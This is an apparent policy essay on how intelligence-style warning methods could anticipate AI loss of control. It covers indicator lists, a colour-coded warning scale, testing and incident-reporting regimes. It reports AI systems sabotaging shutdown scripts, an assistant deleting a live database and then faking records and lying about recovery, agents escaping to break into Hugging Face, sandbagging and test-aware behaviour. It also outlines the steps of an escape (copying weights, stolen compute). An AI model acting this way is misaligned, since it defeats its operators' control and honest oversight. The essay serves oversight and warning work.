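The earliest kind of surprise is the *emergence* of new science. Penicillin is one example, and cold fusion would have been another if it had worked. A warning staff may struggle at first to tell a real breakthrough from a mistake. In a surprise of *timing*, something people expected happens early. For example, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, years ahead of American estimates.

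*Novel applications* are new uses for a technology that may already be familiar. Hobbyists bought small quadcopter drones to take photographs, and soldiers in Ukraine used the same models to drop grenades. *Diffusion* surprises come from how fast and how widely people adopt something. Electric light took almost 70 years after Edison's bulb to reach most American households, while smartphones and language models spread far more quickly.

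The remaining categories are *secondary effects*, such as the cancers that asbestos caused long after builders adopted it for other reasons, and *cascades*, in which several technologies or social changes combine. The internet, for example, reached ordinary people only once they had personal computers and, later, smartphones.

Langan Riekhof and Lin suspect that the greatest risks now lie in unplanned uses and long-term disruption, more than in failing to forecast a particular invention. That seems right for AI, though warning intelligence can help with only some of these risks. An agency can watch for a new use of AI agents, but it can't usefully keep a watch list for effects like those of the printing press, which took generations to appear.

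The definition does not require human intention, so an escaped AI agent and a Chinese cyberweapon can appear on the same list, even though agencies would have to look for them in different places.

The table below gives one concrete surprise for each of RAND's problems. The lead times are rough guesses.

| Surprise | Who or what causes it | Does anyone intend it? | Who would see it first | Likely lead time | Who would have to act |
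|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wonder weapon:** a rival's AI exploits software flaws faster than defenders can fix them | A foreign military or intelligence service | Yes | The rival's engineers, then spies or network defenders | Months with a source inside the programme, otherwise almost none | US Cyber Command, the National Security Agency and the owners of important networks |
| **Systemic shift:** a rival uses AI throughout its sensor networks and can track submarines that used to stay hidden | A foreign government | Yes | Naval intelligence and analysts who study exercises and purchases | Years | The Defense Department and Congress |
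| **Empowered nonexperts:** a small group with little training makes a dangerous pathogen with a chatbot's help | Terrorists or criminals | The group does, but the AI company does not | The AI company, a laboratory supplier or a hospital | Weeks if someone notices the preparations, otherwise none | The FBI and public health agencies |
| **Artificial entity:** a company's agent leaves its test environment and copies itself onto other people's computers | The agent, and weak restrictions on what it could reach | No | The company's engineers or the owner of an invaded computer | Months if earlier tests gave signs, minutes or hours once it is out | The company, then several agencies with no obvious leader |
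| **Instability:** a government sabotages a rival's data centre in the false belief that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead | Two governments that misread each other | The sabotage, but not the war that might follow | Intelligence analysts and diplomats | Days to weeks | The president, the State Department and the military |

Who could warn of a surprise depends on when it comes in the technology's life. In the pathogen example, if the surprise is that a leading company's chatbot can give this kind of help at all, the company may discover it in tests before release or notice the group's conversations afterwards. If the surprise is diffusion, because someone has released a model with the same ability for anyone to download, the group can run it on its own computer and no company will see the conversations. The warning would then have to come from a laboratory supplier or the police.

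The escaped agent is hard to place in any of the Hoover categories. It is closest to a novel application, but in the Hoover examples a person thinks of the new use, whereas the agent would find it on its own.

### Which surprises deserve the effort

A warning staff of 20 people can't watch for every surprise in that table equally well, and people who think AI is dangerous disagree about which to start with.

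In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, published in Foreign Affairs, Chorev and Predd (2025) use past surprises to argue that leaders should plan for the hardest cases. The 9/11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, the Arab revolutions drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine wrecked Joe Biden's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. In each case, they say, policymakers could see many of the underlying forces but mostly failed to plan for their "most challenging manifestations." Chorev and Predd don't claim to know how AI will develop. They think leaders should be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI, because events could force them to make decisions within the decade.

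This is a good reason to plan for a severe surprise, but it helps less in choosing which one, because every row of the table has a most challenging version. The three examples also have the hindsight problem that affects reviews of 9/11, because all three crises happened.

Richard Danzig, who was secretary of the Navy under Bill Clinton and sits on RAND's board, worries that officials will use the prospect of a dramatic future as an excuse to do little now. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he objects to treating AGI like the coming of the Messiah, sweeping away everything before it. He describes progress in AI as "spiky", quick in some areas and slow in others, and says it is already changing how people attack and defend software. The advantage of moving first is large but temporary. A country that uses AI to repair its systems before others use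 AI to attack them will be far safer than one that waits. He says the Defense Department has already been alerted to AI's importance and now needs to act.

Danzig has seen this kind of delay before. In the 1990s he pushed the military to vaccinate some troops against anthrax. Some members of the Joint Staff preferred to wait for a vaccine that would counter every biological threat. He had to bring in Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, to tell them that such a vaccine was a fantasy.

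His co-interviewer, Teddy Collins, had met the opposite problem. Collins worked on the Biden administration's 2024 national security memorandum on AI and found that officials agreed AI would be a very big deal, but would then name one well-defined process that it might speed up by 30 percent in the next 18 months. He thought they were overlooking the more extreme possibilities. Danzig agreed that this was also a problem, and said his old law firm had similarly welcomed the personal computer as a fine machine for word processing.

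Danzig disagrees with Chorev and Predd less than it first seems. A plan for an AI agent that attacks power stations would satisfy all three, because it addresses a severe case and builds on existing abilities. They would probably disagree about how to use staff time. Danzig argues that building expertise and good relations with AI companies now is also the best preparation for an uncertain future. This holds for most cyberattacks, but not for everything in the table. Fixing software faster does little to prepare for a pathogen or an agent that resists being shut down.

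Events have supported Danzig's view of AGI. The agents broke into Hugging Face before Brockman announced the AGI era, so an agency waiting for that announcement would have missed the more important event.

Many participants in a meeting at the US Capitol in September 2025 wanted to replace the term AGI with a description of what AI can do. About 80 people from government, industry and research organisations attended. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and suggests thresholds such as the ability to automate a large part of research and development, operate independently for long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military decisions. Agencies would pair each threshold with signposts they could observe. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-organised and funded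 the meeting, so broad agreement that the risks are serious was to be expected.

Capability thresholds are an improvement because analysts can test for them, but "a large part" and "long periods" are open to interpretation. The speakers offered three different accounts of what would count as AGI: millions of programmers limited only by computing power, "deception machines" that leave governments permanently unsure what is happening, and a system that can "automate the process of automation." Some of the suggested thresholds may also have been crossed already. If an agent that can work for a day without supervision counts as operating independently for a long period, a warning staff that adopts that threshold now will be warning of something that has already happened.

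A capability also isn't yet a warning target, because naming a capability doesn't specify who is in danger. The participants preferred "no-regrets" measures, which would be worth taking under almost any forecast. Such measures partly avoid this problem and are a sensible way to spend money when the experts disagree, but someone still has to choose targets so that analysts know what to look for.

These arguments give good reason to put the escaped agent near the top of the list. An escape could meet Chorev and Predd's standard for severity, and the incidents of 2026 are the kind of uneven, present-day development that Danzig wants officials to notice. Testers can also measure many of the abilities such an agent would need. An escape is also the surprise that security institutions are least prepared to handle.

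### An agent with no government behind it

An AI agent that had escaped from an American company might attack a hospital network or a bank using stolen passwords and rented servers, much as a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service would. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting warned that such failures might look like sustained patterns of behaviour, hard to detect or interrupt, and that computing systems outsiders can't easily inspect would make their origin harder to trace. An agency that has spent decades studying Russian and Chinese hackers will tend to attribute the attack to them. If it is wrong, the United States could retaliate against a country that wasn't involved.

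Even correctly identifying who or what is behind an intrusion may not help much. Governments respond to foreign attackers with sanctions, indictments, threats and sometimes force, which work only if the attacker wants to avoid them. Nobody knows how to deter an AI agent, or whether the idea makes sense. Regulators and courts can deter the company that built the agent, but they work far too slowly to stop an intrusion that is already under way.

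Warning staff have an advantage that they never had against Japan or al-Qaeda. They can run the agent, or have the company run it, thousands of times in invented situations and see what it does. The results depend on how realistic those situations are, though, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

Deciding who is in charge is harder. In a video accompanying his Senate testimony, Mitre says the government should prepare plans for losing control of an AI system, but notes that the government is not developing the technology. Danzig observes that the Army concentrates on land and the Navy on the sea, and that without a service devoted to cyberspace, the Pentagon gives it too little weight in budget and promotion decisions. The risk of an uncontrolled AI agent is even less likely to get anyone's attention. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a coordination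 centre for AI risks, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which the United States created after 9/11 to combine intelligence from different agencies.

Without something like this, agencies could easily repeat the mistake they made with Mihdhar and Hazmi. Suppose an AI agent leaves a company's computers in California and starts running on a server in Frankfurt. The CIA might reasonably see an American company's faulty product, and the FBI might see a problem on a foreign server. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing advanced AI, could say that its job is to test models. The company might still be hoping to fix the problem before anyone notices.

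## Choosing indicators and warning levels

Once a warning staff has ranked the escape of an AI agent as a high priority, it has to list the signs it would expect to see beforehand. Intelligence services have drawn up such lists since about 1948, when they feared a Soviet attack. One early American list apparently had 112 indicators, and British officials cut it to 81 before approving their own version.

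### How analysts build a list

Analysts work backwards from an attack to what an enemy would need in order to carry it out. Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a 1959 article for the CIA's journal, defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviet Union *must* take before it was ready for war. This is stricter than Grabo's definition, which also includes steps that an adversary *may* take. The absence of these optional steps is much less reassuring, because an adversary could attack without them.

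Patton's analysts asked whether the Soviet government would take a given step only after deciding on war, or might also take it as a precaution in a crisis. They also asked what evidence of the step the United States could realistically expect to get, and how long before an attack the step would come. By these criteria, a good sign is observable, early and rare at other times, but few signs are all three. A programme to build more submarines is early and fairly easy to see, but navies build submarines for many reasons. Loading nuclear weapons onto bombers would be much harder to explain away, but might come only hours before the attack.

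To make signs easier to observe, Patton wanted separate lists for people who would notice different things. Staff at the American embassy in Moscow could look for closed subway stations and for fire engines missing from their usual places, which might confirm a suspicion that civil defence preparations were under way. Rail travellers would have a list of things to look for from the train. He admitted that analysts had found no satisfactory indicators for Soviet missiles. He also worried that the time between a decision to attack and the attack itself was shrinking, and that an enemy would have fewer visible preparations to make. Both worries also apply to indicators for AI agents.

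Grabo thought an indicator belonged on the list even if collectors would probably miss it, since they might get lucky. But she thought a major crisis might involve only a small fraction of the items on a long list, and that collectors would see only some of those. She also reported that analysts had mostly given up sorting indicators by how soon an attack would follow. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had moved to the border in early May, so a sign that seemed to mean an attack was imminent came more than three months before the invasion.

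A few years after Patton, *A Study in Indications Methodology* by Ramsey and Boerner tested whether indicators could distinguish one kind of danger from another. Five people with warning experience scored 28 of the 123 indicators on the list used by the National Indications Center, the US warning office. They scored each indicator from +2 to -2 according to how strongly it supported or counted against each of seven explanations, ranging from a surprise attack on the United States to a diplomatic crisis with no military intent. The five scorers agreed closely on many indicators, and some of their disagreements disappeared once they agreed on what the explanations meant.

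Ramsey and Boerner then looked more closely at eight of the indicators. Limited war and guerrilla war had such similar scores that these indicators could hardly distinguish between them. Expanded submarine operations pointed fairly clearly to general war, while new military codes might be preparation for a surprise attack or for something quite different.

An AI warning staff could repeat this exercise in an afternoon. Suppose an AI agent uses a password that nobody gave it. The agent may be pursuing a goal of its own, it may have misread its instructions, an outsider may have hijacked it, or the company may have set its permissions badly. If analysts would expect to see this behavior under all four explanations, then even if it looks alarming, it is a poor indicator of loss of control.

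Grabo wrote that analysts chose indicators by drawing on logic, history, an enemy's military doctrine, and its behavior in a recent crisis. They learned most from crises that ended in war, because they could then be sure that the preparations had been real. Analysts of AI can draw on logic and many test results, but they have no completed loss of control to study.

Researchers had extended the method from armies to cyberattacks before anyone applied it to AI. Lilly, Ablon and colleagues argued in *Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (2019) that NATO governments mostly reacted to cyberattacks after the event and could use warning methods to get ahead of them. They tried their approach on a November 2018 campaign in which the Russian hacking group APT29 sent deceptive emails to US government agencies, think tanks and businesses. A plausible indicator for that kind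 of campaign would be someone registering a web address that closely resembles a government department's. Like an army, though, APT29 was a group of people who had to choose targets and write emails, so analysts could work backwards from those tasks to indicators.

### The first list for AI

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based their framework for AI mainly on four closed discussions that the Institute for Security and Technology held between April and October 2025. Participants came from leading AI companies, research organisations working on safety and security, universities and policy groups. The institute also interviewed AI researchers and engineers, and ran two tabletop exercises, discussions in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. The framework covers general-purpose AI, mainly language models and the agents that companies build on them. It leaves AGI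 out. It has seven indicators:

| Indicator | What it means | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a goal that the operators do not want, while appearing to comply | An agent accepts a new rule, then quietly edits the file that contains it |
| Manipulation | Finding people or situations that are easy to exploit, and exploiting them | A chatbot flatters the few users who respond to flattery and behaves properly with everyone else |
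| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs, by misstatement or omission | An agent reports that its software passed every test when it never ran them |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | An agent disables the script that would switch it off in the middle of a task |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Getting access, data, computing power or human help that nobody approved | An agent finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it |
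| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong goal, which looked like the right one in training | A game-playing system that always found the coin at the right-hand end runs to the right and ignores a coin in the middle |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing good behaviour through updates, user feedback or unusual cases | A medical chatbot becomes more agreeable over a year and stops correcting dangerous mistakes |

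Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or real use, and cite eleven patterns of behaviour as evidence. Palisade Research, which looks for dangerous behaviour in AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 early trials. When the researchers made it clearer that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged it less often but did not stop. That suggests confusion about the instructions explains only part of the behaviour.

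For other indicators the evidence is weaker. None of the eleven patterns appears under unauthorised resource acquisition, although models in one set of experiments occasionally copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to what appeared to be an outside server. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a more recent and much better example. Under goal misgeneralisation, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 files of AI-generated code. Human programmers also write insecure code, so a staff that counts such flaws as a sign of loss of control will get constant warnings from this indicator.

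The list is uneven partly because the institute's staff began with trends and behaviours that worried experts. Patton would have begun with a particular disaster and asked what had to happen first. Because the staff started from recorded behaviour, nobody can dismiss the whole list as science fiction. But the list also puts an agent stealing a password, which any staff worried about an escape would want to know about, beside faults that occur in ordinary software every day.

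It also leaves out *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's distinction between this and *active* loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control. Their working group expected models to gain influence gradually, yet all seven indicators describe what an AI system does. A company whose engineers had stopped reading the code that its agents wrote might set off none of them. A useful eighth indicator would be the share of an agent's important actions that a person checks.

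### The warning levels

The framework turns the indications into a colour-coded scale with five warning levels above a baseline. "Production" in the original means real use rather than research or testing.

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline (white) | Normal operation, with no indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low (green) | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
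| 2, medium (yellow) | Several research findings pointing to the same indicator, or isolated incidents in real use; and/or behaviour that appears in real use but remains sporadic |
| 3, high (orange) | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or signs that once-sporadic behaviour has become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
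| 4, severe (red) | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; evidence of strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency (black) | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale; and/or a system has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects spreading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

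Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took the idea from several existing scales. Britain's terrorism threat levels measure how likely an attack is, while the American DEFCON scale measures how ready the armed forces are. The World Health Organization's pandemic phases mostly tracked the spread of a disease, and the US government's schema for cyber incidents rates how serious a single incident is. The AI scale combines spread and seriousness in one number, which makes it hard to apply to real cases.

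Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no formal position on where the world stands on this scale today, because they consider the question beyond the scope of their research. They warn that loss of control may come about in ways nobody foresaw, that the systems may already be in use at scale by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to contain it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do, however, describe an incident in real use, so anyone who accepts their account has to start at Level 2 or higher. Level 0 requires that nobody has seen any indications, and Level 1 requires that they have appeared only in research.

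### The deleted database

In that 2025 incident, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software, despite repeated and explicit instructions not to make changes. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion. When questioned, it falsely replied that restoring the earlier version was impossible, which delayed the recovery.

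The database deletion could justify a rating of Level 2 ("medium"), Level 3 ("high") or Level 4 ("severe"). Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests Level 2. They also find deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming in it, and two indicators in the same system meet one of the conditions for Level 3. The conditions for Level 4 include three indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

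The wording does not settle which is right, because it is unclear whether all four Level 4 conditions must be met or only one. In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues separate the conditions with semicolons, without an "and" or an "or". The full version adds "and/or", but only before the further condition about systems that undermine safety mechanisms. If any one condition is enough, a single deceptive coding assistant puts the whole world at "severe", and so does any measurable harm. If all four are required, the database case falls short because nothing about it was widespread. A similar list under Level 5 ends in "and", which is some reason to read Level 4 the same way. But on that reading, an agent that hid its actions while shutting down a hospital network might not count as severe until other agents had done something similar.

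The count of three indicators is also less reliable than it looks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give it at the end of a passage that also covers a test of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the model hired a worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots and told him it had a vision impairment. Their account of the database case supports deception and self-preservation more directly than scheming.

The definitions also overlap, so an agent could meet all three with one lie. Hiding an error counts as self-preserving behaviour, making a false statement about the error counts as deception, and inventing a justification for it can count as scheming.

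No one knows why the assistant acted as it did, either. It may have faked the records to avoid being caught, or to make its error messages go away by any means it could find. Its claim that recovery was impossible may have been the kind of mistake language models often make about their own tools. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that the system's objective favoured finishing tasks and minimising errors, without enough limits on how it did so. That is a serious design fault, but it is a different problem from an agent trying to escape correction.

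A better rule would grade incidents separately from the general level of danger. For each incident, investigators would record the harm, how long people took to regain control, and how good the evidence of concealment was. The warning staff would then set the general level from the incidents of the past twelve months. Level 4 might require either serious incidents at several unrelated companies or a single incident in which outside investigators confirmed that operators could not stop the system by normal means. Under this rule, the database case would stay at Level 2, with enough evidence of concealment to justify a closer look. People should settle disagreements about these thresholds before the next incident, because afterwards a company and its critics will each interpret any ambiguous wording in the way that suits them.

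Counting only the past twelve months would also allow the warning level to fall, which matters because officials will soon ignore a level that can only rise. As written, the scale has no rule for lowering the level. Once researchers had published an experiment in which a model deceived its testers, the level could never return to 0, even if every later model was honest.

The levels also need actions attached to them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues want the levels to trigger stronger responses but leave the practical measures to later publications. In Patton's system, analysts who noticed a pattern told collectors what to look for next and gave the government gradually firmer warnings. They might first express a general sense of unease, then warn that war could be imminent if certain further things happened, and only later say they were convinced an attack was coming. Conditional warnings would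 suit AI well. A staff could tell ministers now that it will recommend restricting what AI agents can delete if a second company finds such agents hiding deletions.

Neither Patton nor Grabo thought a scale could replace judgment. Patton was wary of proposals for a machine that would add up indications and give a "temperature" reading, because analysts would have to guess many of the numbers they entered. Grabo wrote that ticking off items on a list had never produced a warning and never would.

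### Early signs and the danger itself

Even with clearer levels, several of the seven indicators may come too late. Military indicators are mostly preparations. Moving brigades to the border reveals something about intention because it is expensive and because a government can still call the invasion off. But when an agent disables its own off switch, people have already lost control of it on a small scale, just as an invasion has already begun when enemy troops cross the border.

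Deception by a deployed agent has the same problem, and if the agent deceives people well, they may find out only after the damage is done. Goal misgeneralisation and drift can appear much earlier, but these faults may not lead to harm, so they are more like poor discipline in an army than mobilisation.

The best defence of the list is that it gives officials lead time, because one model's behaviour can warn them about the next. When o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in an experiment, nothing was at stake. But officials learned that a later model with access to a power company's computers might do the same. They learned this before any such model existed, possibly by a year or more. The warning depends on weak and strong models misbehaving in similar ways, but companies change their training between models. OpenAI, for example, developed training to reduce covert behaviour after testing its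 models for scheming. If the next model behaves well in the same test, the training may have worked, or the model may have recognised the test.

Using Patton's method to work backwards from an escape produces a different list. A company could easily cut off an escaped agent that still needed the company's servers to run its model. To keep running on computers the company does not control, the agent would need a copy of its own weights or another capable model, somewhere to run it, and money or stolen accounts to pay for the computing.

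Most of these steps should leave traces. A leading model's weights are large, so copying them out would require a large data transfer. But companies also move weights between their own data centres, so a transfer's destination is a better sign than its size. For unauthorised resource acquisition, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest watching for unusual permission requests, unexpected network connections and attempts to move data out. Of their seven indicators, this one is closest to mobilisation. It is observable, it comes while people can still reverse the escape, and agents should seldom do it in ordinary work if companies set their permissions sensibly.

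The warning might still come only minutes ahead. This list would also miss an agent that did all its damage in one afternoon from inside a company's network, since it wouldn't need to copy itself anywhere. An agent that runs on a model anyone can download doesn't need to steal the weights.

### Indicators of capability

Analysts can get more notice by watching what models are able to do. In METR's November 2026 update, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure on METR's earlier tasks was about an hour. METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach 40 hours, a working week, about two months after the update, and 160 hours, roughly a working month, a little over nine months after it. The trend may not continue, but officials can use it to estimate rough dates,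 which they can't do with a list of bad behaviours.

Measurement errors have a fairly small effect on these dates. If METR's figures were double the true values, each date would slip by only 3.6 months. In Naam's comparison, the benchmark estimate was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure, a gap of about five doublings, or 18 months. That is little extra time for a government that needs years to set up a new agency. However, the 18-month figure assumes that performance in real work is improving as fast as performance on METR's tasks. If it is improving much more slowly, the delay could be far longer.

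A time horizon cannot show what an agent will choose to do or what it can access. Deleting a database takes seconds, so no measure of long tasks would have warned of the 2025 case. Grabo thought an extraordinary military build-up was often the best sign that a state intended to attack, because states do not usually pay for a build-up they don't expect to use. The same inference does not work for AI, because companies build capable agents that customers will pay for, and an agent's ability to break into a network is no evidence that it will try.

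If AI systems began to do most of the work of building their successors, every other estimate of lead time might become too long. Thresholds for AI that automates AI research are meant to warn of this. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 was more precise than the threshold suggested after the Capitol meeting. It gave two tests for the most serious level of self-improvement. The first, which OpenAI labelled a leading indicator, was a model that worked as a superhuman research scientist. The second, a lagging indicator, was a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. The lagging test is much easier to verify, but by the time a model met it, the company could have gone through several generations of AI.

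Tkeshelashvili and colleagues treat self-improvement as a future form of drift, and suggest watching for unlogged changes to a model or unexpected retraining. These signs would be useful if a system were altering itself in secret, but they would not appear if a company had AI build its next model openly and with full approval, which seems the more likely way for self-improvement to start. A clear sign that research had sped up would mean that officials had less time to find out whether the resulting models were misbehaving, but it would not be evidence that they were.

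Capability and behaviour are therefore more useful together. A lie is of little concern from an agent that can only read files and work for ten minutes, but it may be an emergency from one that can work for 27 hours with an administrator's password. The institute's levels do not distinguish between these cases. A government could use capability to decide how closely to watch, and behaviour to decide when to raise the alarm. Once time horizons pass a working week, for example, it could require companies to report every attempt by an agent to get access it was not given, even if no harm followed. An agency could adopt that trigger now because METR publishes its time horizons, but the attempts are recorded mostly in the companies' own logs.

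## Getting the evidence from companies, evaluators and foreign developers

An analyst who wants to know what an AI agent did inside a San Francisco company has to ask the company, whereas a Cold War analyst could request a satellite photograph of a Soviet tank division. Because the law limits domestic spying, American intelligence agencies can watch a laboratory in Hangzhou more freely than one in California, where more of the strongest models are.

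The company may also be using a model that nobody outside it has seen. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) estimated that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. At the doubling rate that METR found, that lead would let internal models handle tasks nearly 50% longer than public models can. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, and according to CNAS, no one in government oversees the capabilities of such models.

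Officials in late 2026 have several ways to learn about these systems, most of which depend on someone choosing to help:

| Channel | What officials can learn | What they are likely to miss | Does anyone have to provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company disclosures | What an agent did, and the company's explanation | Incidents the company overlooked or preferred to keep quiet | Mostly no |
| Testing by CAISI or its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute | What a model can do, and some of its behaviour | Models the company keeps back, and behaviour in ordinary use | No |
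| Independent evaluators such as METR | Trends in capability, and a second opinion on an incident | Anything beyond the access the company grants | No |
| State and EU reporting laws | Incidents that meet a narrow definition | Break-ins that do little damage | Yes |
| Victims of an intrusion | When it happened, and what it damaged | Who or what was behind it | Depends on the industry and country |
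| Employees | Incidents that stayed inside the company | The full context, and anything they cannot prove | No |
| Chinese papers, patents and downloadable models | Methods, and the abilities of released models | Unreleased models and the chips behind them | No |
| Secret intelligence on China | Chip shipments, plans and perhaps internal models | Whatever the sources cannot reach | No, agencies have to go and get it |

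### Testing before release

CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its main concerns are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). In May 2026, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, though CIO Dive reported that NIST later took the announcement down. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that these earlier agreements did not make the test results public or include every leading developer.

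As of July 2026, CAISI had a budget of about $10 million a year. The UK AI Security Institute had about $88 million, plus priority access to more than $2 billion worth of national computing facilities. Leading American companies were on course to spend over $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or CAISI's annual budget every seven or eight minutes. CNAS and two other think tanks recommend raising CAISI's budget, to figures ranging from $59 million to $100 million a year. The money would pay for more testers, but a company could still decline to give them access to a model.

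President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order creates no mandatory licence. Its tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a model that helped people make pathogens would not count unless it was also good at hacking.

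The order barely applies to models that a company uses only in-house. A developer may ask whether a model under development is covered, but the 30-day testing window is counted back from a planned release, so a model with no planned release has no window. CNAS wants the White House to extend the order to powerful internal models.

Officials finished the detailed framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) reported that officials showed the details only to the companies at a White House meeting. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

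The testing may be less voluntary than it sounds. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that companies have no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic take two of its top models offline. These powers may persuade companies to cooperate, but they also give companies a reason not to search thoroughly for dangerous abilities in their own models.

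### When a model suspects a test

Even testers with full access may not see how a model behaves in use, because it can behave differently when it recognizes that it may be in a test. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Military intelligence has long had a similar problem, since an army that knows when a satellite will pass overhead can hide its tanks from the photographs.

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The institute had run alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend, on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96 percent of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation. This makes good behaviour in those tests weaker evidence, though it does not mean that the model was sure or that it behaved differently as a result.

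Suppose a model would steal a password in 1 of every 100 ordinary tasks, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected nothing, 1,000 test runs would produce about ten thefts, and testers would almost certainly catch it. If it suspected a test 96 percent of the time, testers should expect only 0.4 thefts in 1,000 runs and would have about a two in three chance of seeing none. They would need roughly 7,500 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If customers then gave the model a million tasks a day and it suspected nothing, it would steal 10,000 passwords a day. Only the 96 percent is a real figure. The example also treats considering the possibility of a test as suspecting one, which may be too strong.

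Capability tests have the same weakness. CNAS describes *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms because it detects that it is being evaluated. A low hacking score might therefore mean either that the model can't hack or that it held back.

A model that behaves better in tests may be following a plan to deceive, like a general who hides his tanks, but it might also do so simply because its training rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests. The two explanations have very different implications for loss of control, but in both cases a warning staff should give a bad test result more weight than a good one. The staff also needs evidence from ordinary use, and most of that evidence has to come from the companies.

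### What companies have to report

State law is the main source of reporting duties in the United States, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 set a deadline of 72 hours and take effect at the start of 2027. All three laws use similarly narrow definitions of an incident, and Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met them. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, notes that California officials said the Hugging Face break-in fell below their threshold.

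OpenAI did report that break-in to the European Union's AI Office. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but its definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out an attack that injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. The AI Office still judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

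The US government has mostly relied on asking companies for information. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, after the practice version of the form failed to load. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." No federal law clearly required these disclosures.

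NIST, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published more useful guidance the same month. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, which are events that created a foreseeable risk of a control incident but did not become one. The visa applications probably fit the definition, as does most of what a warning staff would want to hear about, but the guidance is voluntary.

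Companies have made promises of their own. In September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour, along with six new cases (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). Six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They did so under an accord with the White House that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. Auditors may see records that no official has seen, but those who want to keep their clients have some reason to be lenient.

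### How long the news takes

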